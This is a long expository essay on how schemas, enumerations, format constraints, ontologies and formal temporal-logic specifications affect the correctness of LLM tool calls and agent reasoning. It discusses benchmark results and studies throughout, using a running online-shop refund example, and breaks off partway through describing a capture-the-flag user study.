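A *well-formed* call is correct JSON, with its brackets and quotation marks in place. A *valid* call also satisfies the schema. An *intended* call does what the person wanted. Constrained decoding ensures that a call is well-formed and valid, and the refund to card 4471 is both.

Even strong models often produce output that fits the schema but contains wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the true one. GPT-5.4, the overall leader, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time but got 79.8% of the values right, and only 46.9% of its answers were right in every field. The best score for values by any model was 83.0% on ordinary text and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts.

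These figures somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because a value had to match exactly to count. A model that gave a film director's nationality as "United States" instead of "American" scored zero for that field. On a measure that gave credit for partial matches, GPT-5.4 scored 86.9%. The researchers also turned reasoning off or down as far as they could.

Verma measured the validity and correctness of tool calls separately on a public benchmark, using small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid calls every time even without schema enforcement, and enforcing the schema left their shares of correct calls unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%, respectively. For Qwen3-8B, enforcement raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that enforcement fixed calls in which the model had chosen properly but made a formatting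 mistake.

Another part of the same test used requests that none of the available tools could handle, so the right response was to make no call. Mistral-7B made no call in 46.0% of these cases and Qwen3-8B in 91.5%. A schema for refunds can't help much here, because it describes what a refund call looks like but not when to make one.

### The factory experiment

The most striking result in favour of enumerations comes from *The Semantic Training Gap*, in which Chethan (2026) tested an agent that answers questions about factories. The work began with a mistake that Chethan saw during development. Asked about quality problems at "the bonding station", the agent searched the database for a station called BOND-1, but the station's real identifier was S4. Unlike the payment system in the refund example, the database returned an empty result for the unknown name, and the agent reported that there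 were no defects and that quality was excellent. In fact, the bonding station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week.

Chethan then put 72 questions to Qwen3-32B, 12 for each of six simulated businesses, such as an aerospace plant and a drug factory. In one condition, the fields for stations, suppliers and so on accepted any text. In the other, each field accepted only identifiers from an enumeration of those that existed. With free text, the model invented 31 identifiers, and 14 of the 72 results were correct. With enumerations, it invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

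It is less clear what happened in the other 27 free-text cases. The results table lists them as valid queries that found no data, but according to the text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers led to empty results. Chethan also notes that three of the 14 correct values belonged to the wrong business. Either way, the agent did far better with enumerations.

An enumeration stops the model from writing BOND-1, but it also tells the model that the stations are S1 to S6. *Template-as-Ontology* (2026), a companion paper, confirms that the free-text model received the names, types and descriptions of the fields but no list of valid identifiers. Nobody could reliably guess that a bonding station is called S4, so the experiment compares a model that has the information with one that doesn't, as many tests of structured prompts do. A third condition, a free-text field with the list of identifiers in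 its description, is missing and would help separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of the information.

*SilentProbe* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. It studied three fields from real online services that accepted only certain values but had no enumeration in their schemas. For one field, the description listed only some of the values, and agents failed in 88 of 88 attempts. With an enumeration, they failed in none of 89. The descriptions of the other two fields already listed every value. Agents failed in 2 of 93 and 7 of 85 attempts without an enumeration, and in 0 of 90 and 1 of 86 with one. So most of the benefit seems to come from telling the model the options. Enforcement adds a safeguard only where the software actually applies it, and 3 of 395 calls in the study still contained a value outside the enumeration.

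The 72 questions tested to some extent whether the model could choose between valid identifiers, because it had to match "bonding station" to S4 and not to S3. But the enumeration came with context about each station, five of the six businesses had only six stations, and Chethan deliberately left out ambiguous questions. A factory with two bonding stations would have been a better test, since both identifiers would be valid and the model would have to work out which one the engineer meant, as the agent has to with Novak's two cards.

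Chethan concedes that the zero holds "by construction", since the software rejects any identifier that isn't on the list, and that enumerations alone would probably have prevented most of the invented identifiers. Chethan's larger claim is that the agent also benefits from knowing what S4 is. The same code means tablet compression in the drug factory, and the enumeration alone doesn't determine which meaning applies. Chethan assessed this benefit informally and did not measure it.

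### Do format constraints make models reason worse?

Picking the right card takes some reasoning, because the agent has to find the order and see how Novak paid. If enforcing a schema made models worse at reasoning, it could prevent malformed calls but cause more valid calls with the wrong values.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that models generally did worse on three kinds of problem when they had to answer in JSON than when they could write freely. The problems were school maths questions (GSM8K), a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, and a puzzle about tracking objects that people swap. The order of the fields was part of the reason. On the last-letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason" in every JSON response, so it gave its answer before working it out. On classification tasks, where a model chooses from a fixed list,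 JSON often did as well or better. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction helped by ruling out impossible answers, much as an enumeration does.

In a reply, *Say What You Mean*, Kurt objected that the prompts were not comparable. One of the prompts for the JSON condition included the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but did not name a tool, describe the fields or mention JSON. Kurt works at .txt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, so he is not a neutral critic, but readers can verify this criticism by reading the prompt. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with constraints than without them on all three tasks. On the last-letter puzzle, for example, it scored 77% with constraints and 73% without.

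Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, reran the tests and confirmed Kurt's result for that model. With GPT-4o-mini, free text and an enforced schema scored about the same on the maths problems and the last-letters task, but on the swapping puzzle free text scored 95.1% and the schema 89.8%. When the prompt included three worked examples, the gap on the puzzle widened, with free text at 92.7% and the schema at 65.9%. *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, which compared 11 models, found that base models, which have learned only to continue text, often improved under constraints, while models trained to follow instructions often got worse at generating text.

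By 2026 the argument had moved on to which step does the damage. Asking for JSON changes the prompt, and the mask changes which tokens the model can write. Lee and colleagues separated the two by keeping the prompt the same and switching the mask on and off. In six open models, the request for a format cost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy on average and the mask a further 1.6. Verma ran a similar comparison on GSM8K and reached the opposite conclusion:

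| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Verma blames the mask, though the evidence is mostly Llama's loss of 25.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee. They tested eleven open models and found that, with the prompt and output format held fixed, generation with the mask consistently did as well as free generation or better. Much of the improvement came from rules about the answer's content, such as a requirement that it have exactly four letters. Their proof doesn't rule out a result like Llama's, because it takes the reasoning as given, and a mask that covers the whole response can change the reasoning.

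The mask alone can do harm. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-nano lost 59 points on maths problems with an XML grammar, because it filled the answer field with placeholders about how to solve the problem. The same model did slightly better with enforced JSON than in free text. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training had concentrated on JSON.

Enforcing JSON output seems to cause almost no loss of performance in recent commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano all scored at least as well on average with enforced JSON as in free text. Where there is still a loss, letting the model reason first usually removes most of it. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely, then convert the answer to the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*,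 get a similar effect in a single pass by switching the mask on only when the model produces a certain token. Lee and colleagues warn against extending their results to tool calls, where a schema affects more than presentation, so the size of any effect on the refund agent is still uncertain.

### Templates for the reasoning

If the model is going to reason before a tool call, a developer can also give that reasoning a structure. In *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a template with seven steps. The model identifies the available functions, decides whether they are relevant, reads their documentation, extracts the values from the user's request, converts them where necessary, drafts the call and checks it. They compared the template with an instruction to think step by step and with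 no reasoning at all. These are some of the scores on BFCL, the benchmark family that Verma also used:

| Model | No reasoning | Free reasoning | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.52 | 78.70 | 80.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.25 | 80.59 | 80.24 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.50 | 75.05 | 76.81 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.33 | 62.25 | 73.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.55 | 48.94 | 46.88 |

The template modestly improved the scores of GPT-4o and Llama and made no real difference to GPT-4o-mini. Qwen and Mistral did best with no reasoning. Dang and colleagues think that any reasoning may have distracted Qwen because it was trained on direct tool calls, and that Mistral had trouble following the template. On a second benchmark, Nexus, Qwen did best with the template. The template also raised Mistral's score from 9.05 to 20.80, though free reasoning raised it to 22.26.

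All of these models are old, and the comparison again mixes content with form, since "think step by step" contains none of the template's advice about tool calls. That advice is also general. The agent is supposed to take the values from the user's request, but the owner's request doesn't contain the number of Novak's card. The agent needs to look up the order, and a template would reliably prompt it to do so only if the template's author had foreseen that an owner might describe a card without giving its number.

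## How does an ontology fix the meaning of a term?

A typed schema can restrict a customer's status to "active" or "lapsed", but it doesn't determine who counts as active. An ontology is supposed to do that. Computer scientists usually cite *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (Gruber, 1993), which defines an ontology as a specification of a conceptualization. *Ontology (Definition)*, on Gruber's website, describes a conceptualization as the things that people presume to exist in some area of interest and the relationships among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* adds that the aim is practical. A shop's ontology needs to include customers and orders, and its author can leave open the philosophical question of whether an order really exists.

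Suppose the shop owner wants to write only to active customers. A very small ontology might look like this:

```
Classes:   Customer, ActiveCustomer, LapsedCustomer, RecentOrder
Relation:  placed (from a person to an order)
Axiom 1:   Every ActiveCustomer is a Customer.
Axiom 2:   Anyone who placed a RecentOrder is an ActiveCustomer.
Axiom 3:   Nobody is both an ActiveCustomer and a LapsedCustomer.
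```

A class is a kind of thing, such as RecentOrder, which covers orders from the past twelve months. The shop has recorded that Anna Novak placed order 812 and that this order is a RecentOrder. A *reasoner* is a program that works out what follows from axioms and facts. From axiom 2 it infers that Novak is an active customer, and from axiom 1 that she is a customer, although nobody entered either fact. If an old mailing list marks her as lapsed, that contradicts axiom 3, and the reasoner reports the conflict. It can't determine which record is wrong. The list may be out of date, or someone may have mistyped the order's date.

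But order 812 was for the lamp that Novak returned. If the owner doesn't count people who returned everything as active customers, the inference is logically correct but isn't what the owner meant.

### Intended models

In *On the Definition of ‘Ontology’*, Neuhaus summarises and then criticises the most widely cited account of what axioms do, which comes from Guarino, Oberle and Staab. In logic, a *model* (unrelated to language models) is one complete interpretation of a vocabulary, specifying which things exist and which of them each term applies to. A vocabulary without axioms has a huge number of models, and its author intends only some of them. Each axiom excludes the models in which it is false. On this account, an ontology is a set of formulas whose models approximate the intended ones as well as possible.

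The shop's example is small enough to count. Leave returns aside for now, and suppose that every customer has bought something at least once. There are three yes-or-no questions about Novak: whether she has a recent order, whether she is active and whether she is lapsed. That gives eight combinations. Axioms 2 and 3 exclude four of them and allow these:

| Recent order | Active | Lapsed | Does the owner intend it? |
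|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | no |

The axioms allow the third row because axiom 2 makes anyone with a recent order active without requiring every active person to have one. Adding an axiom that every active customer placed a recent order would exclude that row, and adding an axiom that every customer is either active or lapsed would exclude the last one.

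The standard ontology languages treat a missing fact as unknown, not false, which may still surprise a programmer who is used to databases. If the records list someone as active but contain no recent order, the reasoner infers that there is a recent order the records don't include, and it reports no contradiction.

*gUFO* (2026), which presents an ontology of very general categories, uses two terms for how well the axioms match the author's intentions. *Precision* is how well they rule out what the author doesn't intend, and *coverage* is how well they allow what the author does intend. For a finite number of models, one can write them as fractions:

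precision = (models both allowed and intended) / (models allowed)

coverage = (models both allowed and intended) / (models intended)

In the table, precision is 2/4 = 0.50 and coverage is 2/2 = 1. Now take a larger ontology with 10 intended models, whose axioms allow 12 models, 8 of them intended. Its author adds one more axiom, which may be a good one or a clumsy one:

| Ontology | Allowed | Allowed and intended | Precision | Coverage |
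|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| New axiom removes 3 unintended models | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| New axiom removes the same 3 and 2 intended models | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The two axioms have nearly the same precision, but the clumsy one rules out two more situations that the author wanted to allow. Adding axioms cannot bring those situations back, because an axiom only removes models. The author has to find the axiom that is too strong and weaken or delete it. Axiom 2 is too strong once returns are considered, since it excludes the situation in which Novak ordered a lamp, sent it back and counts as lapsed.

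The shop's author can't weaken axiom 2 properly yet, because the ontology has no term for a return. Guarino (2021), in *Computational Ontologies and their Logical Models*, calls this a problem of accuracy and illustrates it with blocks on a table. If "on" is the only relation in the vocabulary, the axioms can exclude every unintended model, yet real arrangements that should count as different may still have the same description. Likewise, the reasoner can't distinguish a customer who kept a lamp from one who returned it. The author needs to add a term for returns before writing any axiom about them.

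An ontology narrows the meaning of a term more than it fixes it. Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, concedes that even an ontology that perfectly matches the intended models only "excludes some absurd interpretations". The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for a much stronger version of this limitation.

Neuhaus objects that the formal account requires too much of the author. Every intended model has to contain the same set of things, so whoever writes an ontology of subways must have all possible passengers in mind, and should include an axiom that at least 7.5 billion things exist. Nobody does this. The objection is a good one against the definition, but a weaker one against the practical idea. The owner doesn't have a list of intended models in their head, but can usually say whether a customer who returned everything is still active.

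Nobody can calculate these fractions for a real ontology, which normally has infinitely many models. *Modelling Ontology Evaluation and Validation*, by Gangemi, Catenacci and colleagues, traces the measures to an analogy with information retrieval, where one can count the relevant documents that a search finds. An ontology has to be compared with the experts' understanding, which is in their heads, so evaluators have to ask them or use a stand-in such as a collection of documents. The engineers call this comparison validation. Gangemi and colleagues suspect that no automatic method will ever be enough.

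The language an ontology is written in also limits how precisely it can define a term. Most ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), which is less expressive than full logic. *gUFO* describes an attempt to fit one detailed ontology into OWL's logic with as little loss as possible. There were 12,288 equally good ways to do it, and each lost some of the original rules.

### Questions over company databases

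Language models already write queries for company databases, so those databases are a natural place to test whether ontologies help AI systems. *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database, such as the average time to settle a claim. In one condition, GPT-4 received the table definitions and wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language. In the other, it received an ontology of the insurance business and wrote a query for a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts that uses the ontology's terms. GPT-4 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly with SQL and 54.2% with the knowledge graph. On questions that needed more than four tables, it got none right with SQL and more than a third right with the graph.

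The two conditions differed in much more than notation. People had written a mapping from the ontology to the tables, and software used it to translate GPT-4's queries into SQL. With the graph, GPT-4 could ask about a policy and its claims without working out how to join the tables, which is probably why the results differed so much on the hardest questions. Sequeda and colleagues worked for data.world, whose platform did the translation. The result is good evidence that it helps to have an expert connect business terms to the data beforehand, but it doesn't show that the axioms helped, because GPT-4 read the ontology as text and nobody tested a version without them.

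Later studies have found gains from much simpler material. A *semantic layer* records a company's approved definitions, such as how to calculate a metric and which tables to join. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 100 questions about a retail database, with and without a semantic-layer document. The document raised the share they answered correctly on the first attempt by 17 to 23 percentage points, and with it the three models did not differ significantly. According to *GROUND* (2026), a follow-up, the document was hand-written and only four kilobytes long, a page or two. The models did better because of the facts it gave them.

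The wording around an ontology's axioms can greatly affect how accurately a language model answers questions. *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata* (2026) reports 100% accuracy with a fully annotated OWL ontology, against 57% with automatically generated SQL. When the researchers changed only how they represented the ontology, keeping the language model, prompt and questions the same, accuracy fell as low as 10%. The paper also cites an earlier comparison by Vejvar and Fujimoto in which models were given only terse descriptions of the data. Graph queries were right 17.2% of the time, against 29.7% for SQL. A formal vocabulary doesn't seem to help a language model much unless it comes with readable labels and explanations.

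### The enterprise-agent study

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, come closer to separating an ontology from the facts in it. They wrote 50 tasks for five businesses, two of them Vietnamese, on matters like interpreting a metric or citing the right regulation. Agents did each task three times under four conditions, on three models, for 1,800 runs in total. One condition supplied no information about the business. Another supplied eight paragraphs of plain text, standing in for what a document search would retrieve. A third supplied an ontology of roles, business concepts and workflows, and the last added a program that scored the agent's answers but didn't change them. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged these scores out of 1:

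| Condition | Financial technology | Insurance | Healthcare | Vietnamese banking | Vietnamese insurance | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Plain text | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Ontology | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Ontology and scoring | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The ontology did beat no information, as the paper emphasises, but plain text did at least as well as the ontology overall. Tuan and Sanyal found no significant difference between the text and the ontology on any of their four measures with Claude. With Gemma 4, the ontology was significantly better on one measure, whether an answer suited the agent's role. The ontology also helped most in the Vietnamese businesses, about which the models presumably knew least, as one would expect if the benefit came mainly from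 new facts.

Tuan and Sanyal reply that their plain text was unusually good because they drew it from the same documents as the ontology. A search through a real company's files would probably do worse. That is a fair point about search, but using the same documents also makes the comparison more informative, because it gave the two conditions similar, though not identical, content. The ontology took up 2,800 to 3,200 tokens and the text about 2,000.

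The ontology made answers worse on a few questions. Asked about the "combined ratio", a standard measure in insurance, Claude scored 0.81 with no added information, 0.93 with plain text and 0.50 with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that added material displaces a model's existing knowledge. But adding plain text raised the score, so the ontology's format or extra length must have played some part.

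The scores should be treated with caution because Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the answers, including its own, and no human expert checked its judgements. Tuan and Sanyal cite research in which AI judges agreed with specialists only 64% to 68% of the time on expert tasks. A bigger problem is that the answer key came from the ontology, so to some extent the study measured how well agents could repeat the ontology. An answer about a business metric scored well if its figures fell within the ontology's listed ranges. An agent that had never seen those ranges could lose marks for a figure that a competent accountant would accept.

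The software converted the ontology to text and put it in the prompt, so none of the axioms worked as formal rules. This is the most important detail for judging what axioms add. Tuan and Sanyal propose a reasoner that would reject answers that contradict the ontology, but they haven't built it. They also warn that each answer would first have to be translated into OWL, which could introduce mistakes.

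When a program enforces axioms, they can prevent violations that facts in a prompt can't. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and neither can see the other's actions. Both could know the limit and still spend $105,000 between them. In Sterling's design, agents only propose actions, and a central program checks each proposal against rules derived from an ontology before anything happens. Sterling proves that such a system never breaks its rules, whatever the agents propose, but points out that the program will enforce a badly written rule just as strictly. For example, if the shop's software enforced axiom 2, nobody could take Novak off the list of active customers.

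None of these studies gave agents the same facts with and without a reasoner checking their work, so they could not measure the separate effect of axioms. Similarly, the factory experiment with station codes did not separate the effect of informing the model from the effect of restricting it, because its list of valid codes did both.

### Agents that share a word

Two programs can use the same ontology term with different meanings. Guarino gives the example of two agents that exchange messages about a "service". One uses the word for a commitment to do something, and the other uses it for the action itself. If both ontologies have only a few loose axioms, some interpretations satisfy both, even though none is intended in both. The agents then appear to agree, which Guarino calls "false agreement". Adding a few axioms to each ontology can rule out these shared interpretations and make the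 conflict visible.

In the 1990s, researchers also tried to standardise the messages themselves. The US research effort behind Gruber's definition produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. An international body called FIPA, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, followed with a similar language later in the decade. A message in either language names an ontology for its content and begins with a verb for the kind of message it is. In simplified form:

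```
(inform
  :sender    shop_agent
  :receiver  mailing_agent
  :ontology  shop_customers
  :content   "ActiveCustomer(novak)")
```

FIPA defined "inform" by the state of mind of the sender. Leaving out a clause about uncertainty, an agent *s* may inform an agent *r* of *p* only if

*B*ₛ(*p*) and not *B*ₛ(*B*ᵣ(*p*) or *B*ᵣ(not *p*))

where *B* stands for belief. The sender must believe *p*, and must not believe that the receiver already has an opinion about it. The purpose of the message is that the receiver comes to believe *p*. Researchers later gave KQML's verbs formal definitions of a similar kind.

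Munindar Singh attacked this approach in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). A standard is only useful if someone can test whether a product complies with it, and testing compliance with FIPA's rule requires knowing what the sending agent believed. The agent's designer might be able to work that out from the code, if the program can be said to have beliefs at all, but an outsider sees only the messages. Two companies could therefore both claim to follow the standard while their agents used "inform" quite differently, and nobody could prove either of them wrong. Singh observed that, after years of use, agents from different vendors or even different research projects still couldn't communicate with each other.

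Singh proposed defining messages by public commitments instead. An agent that sends "inform" commits itself to the truth of the content, and anyone with a record of the messages can hold it to that commitment. If the shop's agent informs the mailing agent that Novak is active, it commits itself to her having placed a recent order, which can be checked against the order log. Outsiders can therefore check the use of "inform", but only if both agents already mean the same thing by "active". That still requires enough shared axioms, or people who have talked to each other.

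### Different meanings, missing concepts and upkeep

People in one company often haven't agreed on what a word like "active" means. A shop's accountant might count anyone with unused store credit as active, while its mailing firm counts anyone who opened an email this year. No axiom can settle which of them is right. At best, an ontology can produce a contradiction when somebody combines their records, and the owner can then replace the term with two, such as "credit holder" and "reader".

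Many widely shared ontologies can't do even this, because their designers leave them vague on purpose to suit more users. Guarino argues that a vague vocabulary helps people exchange data only if they already agree on what the words mean. In a 1998 paper, he wrote that a detailed ontology can help people reach agreement but is harder to write and harder for programs to reason with. He suggested keeping detailed ontologies for reference and running everyday systems on coarser ones.

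Missing concepts can be more dangerous than vague ones, because no contradiction appears. In *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an agent planned trips using an ontology in which a hotel had a name, a city, a room type and a price, but no minimum stay or number of guests. The agent could therefore book a cheap room that was too small for the party without violating any axiom.

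Ontologies also need maintenance, and Tuan and Sanyal note that the cost grows with how often regulations change. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) describes a company database assistant that uses a knowledge graph built from table definitions, old queries, documents and company jargon. The company refreshes the graph regularly. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) reports that its agent answered 515 of 547 questions correctly, and attributes most of the remaining failures to the quirks of particular database systems and to semantic layers that weren't yet mature.

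### Can models write the ontologies?

Evidence is mixed on whether language models can draft and revise ontologies themselves, which is the usual reply to complaints about cost. Sterling reviews several studies and concludes that models are worse than people at creating ontologies, though one benchmark found them better at reasoning over an existing ontology. Another study found that models can produce better ontologies than novice engineers. Sterling reconciles these results by arguing that models do well on subjects that people have already documented thoroughly. When researchers gave models well-structured gibberish, which nobody could have documented, the models couldn't organise it into an ontology. A particular shop's definition of "active customer" is closer to the gibberish than to a well-documented subject like medicine, since the owner has probably never written it down.

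Sterling therefore has a human expert write the ontology and a model derive the agents' roles and rules from it. Sterling has done this for seven subjects, but reports it as experience, not as a controlled test. Sterling also recommends giving the model the prose manual for Basic Formal Ontology, a general ontology, rather than the OWL version, because the formal version lacks the explanations that a language model needs. This advice fits the database results well.

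Zhang and colleagues go further and let models do nearly all the work. Their system, OaK, drafts an ontology from a description of the task and some training examples. A reasoner checks the draft for contradictions, such as definitions that imply a restaurant is a kind of city. The system then fills in a knowledge graph, writes functions to search it and tries the task. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, examines the attempts and their official scores and suggests repairs, for up to five rounds.

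This is how OaK found the missing facts about hotels. The reasoner found no inconsistency in the first version. The judge noticed the omission and added fields for minimum nights and maximum occupancy. The plans were still wrong because the function that chose hotels didn't use the new fields, so the judge had that function rewritten too.

With DeepSeek-v4-flash, 55.9% of OaK's travel plans met every requirement, compared with 51.5% for the best rival method and 15.3% for a basic agent. On a set of customer-records tasks for businesses that sell to other businesses, OaK scored 78.4% and the best rival 66.4%. When Zhang and colleagues removed either the functions or the repeated repairs, performance fell substantially. They didn't test OaK without the reasoner, so it is again unclear how much the logical checks contributed.

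OaK's repairs depended on training tasks with official scores. The judge model used those scores to identify which plans had failed, and somebody had to supply that information about intent. The shop has no comparable information about "active customer" until the owner goes through some names and decides, for example, whether Novak belongs on the list.

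## Can people write and check formal requirements correctly?

An ontology gives words like "customer" and "refund" a more definite meaning, and a formal requirement uses such words to state what a program must do. One common kind is a pair of conditions on a program. The *precondition* must be true before the program runs, and the *postcondition* must be true when it finishes. For the shop's refunds, the pair might be:

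```
refund(order, cents)
  precondition:  cents > 0 and refunded(order) + cents <= paid(order)
  postcondition: refunded(order) = refunded_before(order) + cents
```

Computer scientists write this as {*P*} *S* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* is true when program *S* starts, and *S* finishes, then *Q* is true at the end. Anna Novak paid 3,000 cents for her lamp and has not been refunded anything, so a refund of 3,000 meets the precondition. Afterwards, the total refunded on her order must be 3,000. A second refund would not meet the precondition, so the two conditions would not restrict what the program does, and it could refuse or pay her twice. The program could also send the money to the wrong card, because neither condition mentions cards.

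A postcondition describes the end of a single run. An agent that handles orders all day also needs rules about what happens when, and engineers often write these in *linear temporal logic* (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of states, such as the history of one order:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held in the warehouse | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
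| Paid | no | no | no | yes | yes |

"Always held" is false, because the order leaves the warehouse in state 4. "Eventually paid" is true, because payment arrives in that state. "Held until paid" is also true. In general, "*x* until *y*" is true if there is some state *k* such that

*y* is true in state *k*, and *x* is true in every state before *k*

This differs from everyday English in two ways. The payment must eventually arrive, so an order that the shop holds forever without payment violates "held until paid". The shop may also keep holding the order after payment, because the formula only restricts the states before payment.

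One English sentence can correspond to more than one formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people to translate sentences about a panel of coloured lights, including the phrase "Blue will turn on". They had this formula in mind:

```
eventually(blue)
```

Some students wrote this one instead:

```
(not blue) and eventually(blue)
```

If the blue light is on in every state, the first formula is true and the second is false. The students had taken "turn on" to mean a change from off to on, which Greenman and colleagues accept as a reasonable reading. Either formula removes the ambiguity, but someone has to notice that "turn on" can be read in two ways.

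### What formality can reveal

In *On Formalism in Specifications* (1985), Bertrand Meyer made the classic argument that formality helps people notice such choices. He criticised a published prose description of a small programming problem and offered a mathematical version. The problem is to break a text into lines no longer than a fixed length, with as many words as possible on each line.

Two computer scientists, Goodenough and Gerhart, had written the prose as a longer and clearer version of an earlier description. Meyer wrote that if there was ever a careful prose specification of a programming problem, "this is it". He still found six of his seven "sins" of specification in it, according to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), a blog post with the same title as his article. His list includes silence (leaving out a feature of the problem), overspecification (describing a possible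 solution instead of the problem), ambiguity, contradiction and noise.

A tiny case shows how a formula can force the issue. Suppose that a line holds nine characters and the text is "we all agree". There are two ways to set it on two lines:

```
we all        we
agree         all agree
```

The requirement "as many words as possible on each line" is less definite than it sounds, because the first line can hold two words only if the second holds one, and vice versa. Someone who writes it as mathematics has to decide what to maximise or minimise. Filling the lines from the top allows only the layout on the left, while using the fewest lines allows both layouts.

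Meyer's article is good evidence that formalising a text can expose faults that careful writers missed. It is weaker evidence of how well people in general would do, because Meyer picked the example and was already an expert in the notation. Hall (1990), in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods*, complained that there was little published evidence for or against formal methods and that much of the debate rested on assertion. Few researchers have since tested whether people can write and read the formulas.

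### Writing temporal logic

Greenman and colleagues started their project after a roboticist gave a research talk that began with a short introduction to LTL. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience seemed to notice. They then tested people on translation in both directions. A first round with 90 students produced the questions, and three later rounds measured the errors:

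| Participants | Errors from English to LTL | Errors from LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

All the students had taken a course that covered LTL. The researchers had all used or studied it before, and most worked at least partly in formal methods. They still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong, even though the sentences described only three lights. Errors were about twice as common in writing formulas as in reading them, and writing errors are the kind that end up in a system.

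The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". A formula without a temporal operator applies only to the first state. Suppose that the shop must never ship an order once it has refunded it, and that "refund" and "ship" mark the states in which those things happen. Here are three attempts:

```
refund => not ship
always(refund => not ship)
always(refund => always(not ship))
```

The arrow means "if ... then". The first formula applies only to the first state, where it forbids the shop from both refunding and shipping an order. The second forbids doing both in the same state, so the shop could still refund an order on Monday and ship it on Tuesday. Only the third expresses the rule, which any warehouse worker would probably understand from the English sentence "if we refund an order, we don't ship it".

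Experts had trouble with a sentence that required the red light to be on in exactly one state, whether at the start or later. Four of the researchers' answers contained an error like the one in this formula:

```
eventually(red and next(always(not red)))
```

"Next" refers to the following state. The formula seems to describe a light that comes on once and then stays off. But if the light goes on, off, on and then off forever, the formula is true because of the second flash, even though the light was on in two states. A correct version has to rule out earlier flashes as well:

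```
(not red) until (red and next(always(not red)))
```

The word "until" caused problems too. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of believing that "*x* until *y*" can be true even if *y* never happens.

Some of the errors may be due to ambiguous English. In 2021, 18 student answers were correct under a reasonable reading that the researchers hadn't intended. After the researchers reworded some of the sentences, only one such answer appeared in the next round, although that round was much smaller. The survey also asked students to check only the grammar of their formulas, without using the software that normally tests what a formula means. People at work would have that software and a real task, so they might do better. But Greenman and colleagues point out that a tool won't catch every mistake, because a program and its formula can be wrong in the same way.

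Small changes to the notation seemed to help. One version of LTL used the word "after" to mean "in the next state". Students wrote "*x* after *y*", as in English, and the software accepted this because it treated the spaces between terms as "and". Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator "next_state" for the following class, and their data suggest this helped. The board that maintains Alloy, the modelling language behind this notation, also agreed to change the rule about spaces, so formulas like the students' now produce an error message. Greenman and colleagues doubt that better lectures alone would correct the deeper misunderstandings, citing research showing that people overcome such beliefs more readily through active exercises.

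### The capture-the-flag experiment

Most people who use an AI system will never write a temporal formula, but someone may ask them to approve one. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check such formulas. The title refers to *signal temporal logic*, which adds measurements and time limits to LTL. For example, a formula in this logic can require that a robot reach a certain square within 20 steps.

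The 62 participants included volunteers from the general public and people from formal-methods research groups. They learned the rules of a simple game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue robot has to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which never move. They also learned to read the notation and did practice questions with feedback. Each of them then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. A case consisted of a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans, and there were three possible answers:

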